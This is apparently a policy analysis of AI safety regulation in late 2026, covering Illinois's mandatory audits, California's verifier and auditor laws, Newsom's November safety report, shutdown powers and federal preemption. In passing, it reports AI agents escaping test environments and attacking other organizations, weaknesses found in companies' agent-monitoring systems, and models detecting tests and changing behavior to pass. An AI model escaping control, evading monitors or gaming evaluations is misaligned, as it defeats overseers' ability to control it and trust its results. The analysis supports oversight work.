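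Regulators could look at smaller failures instead, as a chemical plant can learn from a leak that injures nobody. The losses of control that OpenAI reported during testing might be AI's closest equivalent to pounds of chemicals released. But like the factories' reports, these figures depend on how carefully each company counts, so California could use them to judge safety plans only if it could also check the counting.

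## Can independent auditors make a self-written plan a real check?

An independent auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, and nobody routinely does this in California. Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028, but it won't require the auditor to judge whether the plan is any good, and it lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

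### How the Illinois audit works

Every large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April.

The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few such experts could probably qualify. The AI company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

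The act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owns shares in OpenAI clearly can't audit OpenAI. It's less clear whether the rule excludes a firm that earns consulting fees from the company it would audit, because a contract with a company isn't obviously an interest *in* it. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promoted to other companies. If Anthropic also wanted Accenture as its Illinois auditor, a court might have to decide whether that relationship disqualified the firm.

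The company must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including full versions of documents it has published with redactions. To protect trade secrets or security, it may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests on the models. An auditor who doubted a test result might therefore have to rely on the company's records of how it got that result.

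The auditor then signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on safety plans, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The report must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The auditor must disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest. The audit doesn't cover the separate rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, so an auditor has no clear duty to look for incidents the company failed to report.

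Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions in that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps by subpoena.

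A company that skips its audit faces the same maximum penalties as one that breaks its plan. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty of its own, but it could provide much of the evidence the attorney general would need to sue the company for breaking its plan. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Following a plan and having a good one

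Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from "self-reported compliance measures" towards independent verification. That is right about compliance, but an Illinois auditor will compare a developer's conduct largely with a document the developer wrote. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. The act requires the auditor to check whether the developer followed its plan, but not whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe.

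Suppose a developer's plan promises to test each model for biological weapons risk before release, using only a public set of multiple-choice questions. If a model gets more than 90 percent right, senior managers must meet to discuss the result. A new model gets 94 percent, so the managers meet for twenty minutes, decide that the score isn't alarming and release the model with no extra safeguards. The auditor finds the test result and the minutes of the meeting, and correctly reports that the company complied. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether the model could guide a novice through growing and spreading a pathogen, and the plan didn't require safeguards at any score.

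Suppose a rival promises outside testers ten weeks with each model and gives them nine. Its auditor may have to report a material deviation, even though the rival tested far more thoroughly. Anyone who only counted clean audits would trust the less thorough company, and a developer that wanted a clean audit would have another reason to promise less.

In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar exercise in March. An auditor who only had to check that a company monitored its agents as promised could have confirmed that the system was running without finding any of these flaws.

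An Illinois auditor can criticize the plan itself to some extent. A plan must address all ten subjects, so the auditor could object to one like xAI's June document, which doesn't describe how the company uses third parties to assess its models. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements. If a company publicly said its multiple-choice test proved its model was safe, the auditor could question that claim even if the company had followed its plan.

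Checking compliance is still useful because outsiders can rarely tell when a company is quietly ignoring a good plan. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to argue from OpenAI's published documents. An auditor could have asked to see what OpenAI's experts had examined before they confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But the auditor would still have had to choose between two readings of the plan, with no guidance from the act.

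However, the audit cannot replace a check before release, because people could use a model for months before anyone outside the company learned that the developer had skipped a promised test.

### California and New York don't require an audit

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the methods for assessing them. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing a body that has lost its independence or misrepresented something in an audit report.

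The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets these organizations charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control. Each organization must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

Because their expertise is in risk, these bodies could judge whether a safety plan is good enough, which Illinois doesn't ask its auditors to do. But SB 813 expressly doesn't require developers to engage one, or to undergo an audit, to develop or release a model. CIO Dive summarizes the law as establishing how outside bodies can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, but the law doesn't require them to make those assessments in order to register.

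Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for assessment. One would have let a developer use a model's certification as a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Fewer developers will probably seek an assessment as a result, but a lenient certifier can't shield a company from claims by people its model has hurt.

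AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. It regulates auditors but leaves it to other laws to require audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version, describes the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under state statutes. Such standards could matter for the companion chatbots covered by SB 1119, which requires outside audits, but they will matter less for safety plans because SB 53 doesn't require outside audits.

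An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025.

As things stand, Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but will have no official list of qualified ones, while California will have a list but won't require audits. A developer could choose a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit, but neither state requires that.

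### What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors?

A company can pressure its auditor by threatening to hire someone else the next year, even if the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result. If the Illinois audit requirement covers five to eight developers, as Brookings' estimate for California suggests, a specialist audit firm that loses one client may lose a large part of its income. The Illinois act doesn't bar a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report, and it doesn't require anyone to re-check an auditor's work.

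The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants had to have yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accuracy.

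Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent re-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

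Plants with the new audits then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked at both groups of plants and reported more honestly under the new system, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the false readings.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 | California's SB 813 |
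|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | Random assignment | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The company | A central pool | The company | The company |
| Must someone repeat some of the checks? | No | Yes | No | No |

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect, or that central payment alone would make AI audits honest. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that polluted too much, so plants had more to fear from an honest report than an AI developer facing a $1 million penalty does.

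Pollution is also easier to re-check. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the numbers. A second auditor could re-check some promises in a safety plan, such as how many days outside testers would get, by looking up the records. But if a plan promises that managers will give a test result "appropriate consideration", a second auditor who disagreed with the first would have no measurement to show who was right.

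Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, the first two practices that the Gujarat researchers changed. It improves on the old Gujarat system by making companies publish the reports and the auditors' methods, so other experts can criticize an audit that looks too lenient, and a well-known auditor has a reputation to lose. This will work less well if the company redacts the passages that critics would need. A proposal for the state to license auditors and assign them to companies would come closer to the Gujarat reform.

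### What AI evaluators say about their own independence

AI companies already let outside organizations test some of their models. Most of this work evaluates what a model can do rather than auditing whether the company kept its promises. In a post about its role, METR said it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. But developers may hire the same organizations or experts when they need an auditor under Illinois law.

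These evaluators acknowledge the pressure on them. METR disclosed in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. It also shares a research center with some AI company staff, and some people working on that project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

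METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator still needs access. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could give it less time or fewer models, and a ban on paying for results wouldn't prevent that.

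Outside evaluators already have little time to test models before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and still received only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organization that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

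Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks outside evaluations are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require these evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's act does part of what he wants by requiring developers to have an audit and hand over the necessary materials. But it requires an audit of the company, not an evaluation of each model, and it sets no minimum time for either.

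OpenAI also had considerable control over the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter to the company on 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, given METR and Redwood Research data on only one week of the operation, and limited their access in other ways. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". METR could still publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI despite their cordial relationship, but it couldn't report what happened in the weeks for which it had no data.

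An auditor also needs employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but either way, other employees may become more cautious about talking to auditors.

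Illinois could have dealt with this problem but didn't. The whistleblower section of its act doesn't list the auditor among those who may receive a protected report. An engineer who tells the auditor that her company skipped a promised test would therefore be better protected if she also told the attorney general.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Only a few dozen evaluation organizations exist worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted laws on independent verification organizations. That would be plenty for eight Illinois audits a year if every organization could do one, but many probably couldn't. A laboratory that tests models for biological risk may know little about auditing internal controls, and an accounting firm may not understand the biological tests.

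Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would make the shortage worse. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the AI companies during their careers. A rule that barred an auditor from examining a former employer for a few years would be more practical than a ban on all past connections. Illinois has neither rule and only requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them.

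How serious the shortage is depends on what the state wants auditors to do. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes ordinary auditing skills and some technical help, so large accounting firms could probably train enough people by 2028. Judging whether those tests were difficult enough takes people who could have designed better ones. They are much scarcer, and AI companies also want to hire them.

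Money may ease the shortage. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and few of them can count on donations of that size. A law requiring yearly audits would give auditors a steady income, but the companies they audit would pay them directly unless a state collected the fees and paid the auditors itself.

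### Cost, trade secrets and missing standards

No company has yet had an audit under the Illinois act, so nobody knows what one will cost. If an audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Since the audit covers the past year, it doesn't have to delay a release. The more realistic worry at that price is that a company willing to accept the publicity could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the $1 million penalty.

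Companies have a better complaint about duplication. If several states required different audits of much the same conduct, developers would pay several times for little extra safety. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepare for similar requirements. OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This suggests that the company considers the overall burden tolerable, though it may not support every clause.

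Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because an auditor may see model designs, unreleased test results and descriptions of weak points in a company's security. Even a careful organization can be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

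Illinois addresses this concern with on-site reading, confidentiality rules, redactions and a public records exemption for auditors' working papers that reach the state. Those protections seem adequate, and they may go too far. An auditor who can't take notes or keep copies will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later. A second auditor would also find it hard to repeat the work, and repeat checks were part of what made the Gujarat system effective. A state could protect secrets and still allow re-checks by requiring the company to keep everything the auditor saw, in a secure room if necessary. The Illinois act requires the company to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but has no such rule for the underlying evidence.

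The third objection is that AI auditing has no agreed standards. According to an automated hearing summary by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, testified in favor of the bill and compared AI audits to financial audits, which let people trust a company's accounts. But financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, so the comparison supports the Chamber's position as much as the coalition's.

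Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with companies or what their reports must include. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behavior to pass. So even if an auditor confirms that a company ran a test as promised, the result could be misleading.

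These are strong reasons not to treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe, but weaker reasons to do without audits. An auditor doesn't need a science of evaluation to establish that a company skipped a test or gave its outside testers half the promised time. Auditors can start by checking promises like these while better standards develop. SB 813 may help, since it requires California's agency to convene working groups on standards before it designates anyone. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have a say in how the state judges their potential auditors.

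## Could government standards replace self-written plans, or federal law remove them?

Neither has happened so far. In November 2026 California's government recommended minimum safety standards that would limit how weak a company's plan could be, but as of 4 December nobody had introduced a bill to create them. A sponsor of the main bill in Congress that could override the state laws now wants to keep the stricter ones, and Democrats, many of whom want tougher AI rules, take control of both houses in January.

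### What California's report recommends

Governor Newsom ordered the report in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how the state could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety plans and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that he had rejected a kill switch two years earlier when he vetoed SB 1047.

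California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released the report on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report and proposes that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. Most of the report's recommendations address a specific gap in SB 53.

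| Recommendation | California's law now | Weakness it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety and security standards set by the state | Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards | A company can comply with a plan that demands little |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | A company must disclose how far it used outsiders but needn't use any | Nobody outside the company has to check a model |
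| State-licensed verifiers, whom officials might assign | Using a state-designated verifier is voluntary | Companies can choose and pay the people who check them |
| Incident reports within 48 hours, including losses of control that hurt nobody | 15 days, and mostly only after injury or catastrophe | A model can escape without the state hearing of it |
| Reports on the use of AI to build AI, and a power to limit it | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The state knows little about models that companies use only internally |
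| Emergency shutdown orders | Penalties after a violation | No official has clear power to stop a dangerous model |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | SB 53's new protection covers only employees in safety roles | Contractors who test models risk retaliation |

The governor's announcement applies the standards to "all AI companies". In a fuller account, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, says they apply only to large frontier developers. He is probably right, since rules on catastrophic risk would make little sense for a start-up that sells a scheduling chatbot.

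The report would make that group somewhat larger. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the idea of counting a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. Its statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive reactions. Today a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and hardly any customers doesn't need a safety plan, however dangerous its models are.

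Companies would apparently still write their own plans, but the state would set the minimum they had to promise. If a standard required outside testers to try to break a model's safeguards before its release, a company could still choose the testers' methods or give them extra time, but a plan without outside testers would no longer comply.

Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The state therefore wouldn't have to write every test. The company would have to prove compliance. If it couldn't, Wiblin writes, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. This would be a much stronger incentive than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

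The report is less definite about who should hire the verifiers. It recommends that the state consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the report excellent, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Letting companies do both would repeat the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

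The proposed incident rule would close the gap exposed by the attack on Hugging Face by requiring companies to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. Most reports would be due within two days, compared with three in New York and Illinois.

### AI that builds AI, and the power to shut it down

The report's most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A company might then produce several generations of models without releasing any. SB 53 requires transparency reports only at release, so the public might not learn about the first generation until the company already had the fourth.

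Companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. But the report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page calling for an immediate cap, quotes that line.

A cap would be hard to define. Wiblin warns that companies might label AI research as other work. If a model rewrites software that speeds up both customer service and the training of the next model, a company could count the work as customer service. Legislators would need a definition that an outside verifier could apply to a company's computing records.

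Each company would need a tested procedure for shutting down its models in an emergency, and an independent evaluator would check it. The company would have to look for ways the shutdown might fail, for example because the model resisted or had copied its weights elsewhere. If catastrophe was imminent and the company wasn't acting, state officials could order a shutdown.

The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. If one faulty tool let a model attack outside networks, for example, they might be limited to ordering the company to disconnect that tool. They would have to withdraw the order once the danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

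This power would probably have made little difference in July, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. It would also be of limited use against a model whose weights people had already downloaded. It would be more useful against a continuing danger that the company knows about but doesn't want to stop, perhaps because millions of customers use the model.

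### Where the legislation stands

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He expected the next administration to finish the work anyway, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

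By 1 December he was describing several bills. He said four lawmakers had drafted legislation based on the report but didn't name them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws — before they pass* (2026) mentions proposals by two state senators. Josh Becker wants a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also plans to issue an executive order in the week of 7 December that would let state agencies start preparing for these laws before the legislature passes them.

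His 30 days will almost certainly run out first. All bills from the old legislative session died on 30 November. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then recesses until 4 January. Newsom could call a special session before then, but Micheli thinks that's unlikely. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office on 4 January, so he will probably make the decision.

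Becerra has moved towards Newsom's position since the election campaign. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's ideas (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). In November, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

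Wiblin points out that Becerra's list didn't include the cap on automated AI research. Becerra may simply have been brief, and he said he would go further where the evidence called for it. But the cap would interfere most directly with the companies' plans, so a new governor would find it the easiest recommendation to give up in negotiations.

A law passed in the 2027 ordinary session would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats, but a few who disliked the strongest provisions could withhold their votes until those provisions were weakened.

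A special session is the other way to save time. CalMatters reports that a law passed in one could take effect immediately, but Wiblin says that a law passed by a simple majority takes effect about three months after the session ends. California's constitution supports Wiblin. If Becerra called a special session in January and it ended on 31 March, the new rules would take effect around the start of July.

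### The case against standards written by the state

A minimum standard is useful only if it measures something that matters, and the science of testing AI is still immature. If the state set a maximum score on one biological weapons test, companies could train their models to do badly on that test without making them much safer. A company might also stop running harder tests because passing the official one was enough to comply.

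This is a good argument against pass marks, but many of the recommendations don't involve one. Officials can check whether a company reported an escape within 48 hours, gave verifiers the access they needed, or rehearsed a shutdown without agreeing on how to measure catastrophic risk. The objection is strongest against recommendations that require the state to judge danger, such as deciding when automated AI research has become too risky. California could adopt the first kind of rule in 2027 and add numerical limits only when it had reliable tests.

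The state also has few people who could write or revise such standards, and it competes with the companies for them. For example, two contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* have since moved, Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Wiblin, who favors the plan, agrees that there aren't enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. He wants the legislature to fund the agencies properly and wants hiring to start early.

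Newsom argued in his 2024 veto message that fixed rules become outdated. He wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", a line quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

An agency can revise its rules faster than a legislature can amend a law. An earlier version of SB 813 would have used this approach, with a state commission writing both minimum standards and more advanced ones reflecting emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. But an agency can also weaken its standards, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby it to do so. Publishing each change with the evidence for it would help outsiders notice if the agency weakened them.

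Cost is a weaker objection for the richest developers. If permanent outside evaluators cost $10 million a year, a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million would spend 2 percent of its revenue on them, and the leading developers would spend a fraction of 1 percent. The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The burden would be more serious for a company with little revenue that the law covered because of its research spending. Such a company might also have to postpone training while it waited for one of the few licensed verifiers.

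John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, would start with mandatory transparency instead. A state that publishes a standard before it knows what works may give people false confidence and make the wrong practice hard to change. California's law is less than a year old, so waiting to see what it reveals before replacing parts of it would normally be reasonable.

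But SB 53 can't supply some of the evidence this argument relies on. The state's first incident totals, due in 2027, may leave out the July attack, because the law probably didn't require OpenAI to report it. Waiting won't reveal how common harmless escapes are if companies don't have to report them. A wider reporting rule would therefore suit Bailey's approach as well as Newsom's.

Ziosi and colleagues, who defend SB 53, also accept that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. These proposals overlap with much of the November report, though Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious about timing.

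### How the federal government could override state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt SB 53 by passing a law, but a president can't do so with an executive order alone.

President Trump tried to pressure the states without waiting for Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. A state might drop even a valid law to protect its funding.

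The order's effect on California's laws was unclear when Trump signed it. According to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, the order exempts laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, and officials may add other topics later. Safety plans for frontier models aren't among the named exemptions. State Senator Becker predicted "massive confusion in the industry". The order didn't change SB 53, which took effect three weeks later.

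The most direct threat to state laws in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of a draft they published in June, which would have preempted state rules for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

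The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Most of SB 53 falls under those subjects. If "new" means only duties created after the bill passes, SB 53 might survive, but California couldn't adopt its 48-hour reporting rule or require audits.

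On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, making the federal rules a floor. For example, if Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident and California gave them 48 hours, a company in California would still have to meet the 48-hour deadline. If the federal rules were a ceiling instead, the company could take 15 days.

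Trahan hasn't released bill text to match her outline, so only the stricter form of preemption has been written into a bill. But political support has shifted toward her approach. Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a floor.

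The November elections made a weak federal law that overrides state laws much less likely. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiblin has heard in Washington that preemption is essentially no longer being considered for the rest of the current Congress, though this is secondhand and comes from someone who opposes preemption.

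Trump could veto a strong federal law. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans may support such a law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making frontier developers adopt a risk framework, but it considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces another outline, which two Democrats and a Republican published on 19 November.

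Lieu hopes to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill probably wouldn't have applied to that attack, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. California's proposal is broader because it is based on the danger a model poses, whether or not the company has released it.

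### Could courts strike the state laws down?

A company could also challenge a state law as unconstitutional, even if Congress does nothing. SB 53 requires companies to publish information, so one likely argument is that this compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

xAI has already tried this argument against another California law, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block that law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The judge criticized its use of "generalizations and hypotheticals", Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The ruling didn't finally decide whether the law was constitutional.

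Courts usually allow the government to require factual information about a product, as it does on food labels. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* explains that xAI wants to limit this rule to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. If courts agreed, much of financial, environmental and health disclosure law would be in doubt, which makes courts less likely to accept xAI's argument, at least in its broadest form.

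SB 53 is somewhat easier to attack than the training-data law because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a matter of opinion, unlike its release date. In 2024 a federal appeals court told a lower court to block part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The appeals court thought the law probably compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. California could reply that SB 53 lets a company describe its own methods and results, and doesn't require it to call any model dangerous.

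The other main argument is that California is regulating national commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long read this as limiting state laws even if Congress hasn't acted. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. The law treated farmers in California and other states alike, and its effects outside California weren't enough to invalidate it.

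SB 53 also treats developers alike wherever they are based, so the pork case helps California. But selling a product in the state differs from doing research somewhere else. If California limited the computing power a company could use for automated research at a Texas data center, on a model it had never offered to Californians, a judge might well find that the state had exceeded its authority. The state would have a better case if the company's researchers worked in San Francisco.

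The proposals would therefore change the legal risk as well as the companies' duties. A shutdown order doesn't compel a company to publish anything, so the speech argument would matter less. The company could instead claim that the state deprived it of property without due process. Courts generally let officials act first in a real emergency if the owner gets a prompt hearing afterwards. The recommended court review and limits on shutdown orders should help the state defend them. Wiblin lists free speech, reach beyond the state's borders and due process as the likeliest grounds for a challenge, and he urges the bills' drafters to prepare for all three.

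### A voluntary accord and "reverse federalism"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which is his administration's main alternative to binding rules. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It leaves room for regulation later, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

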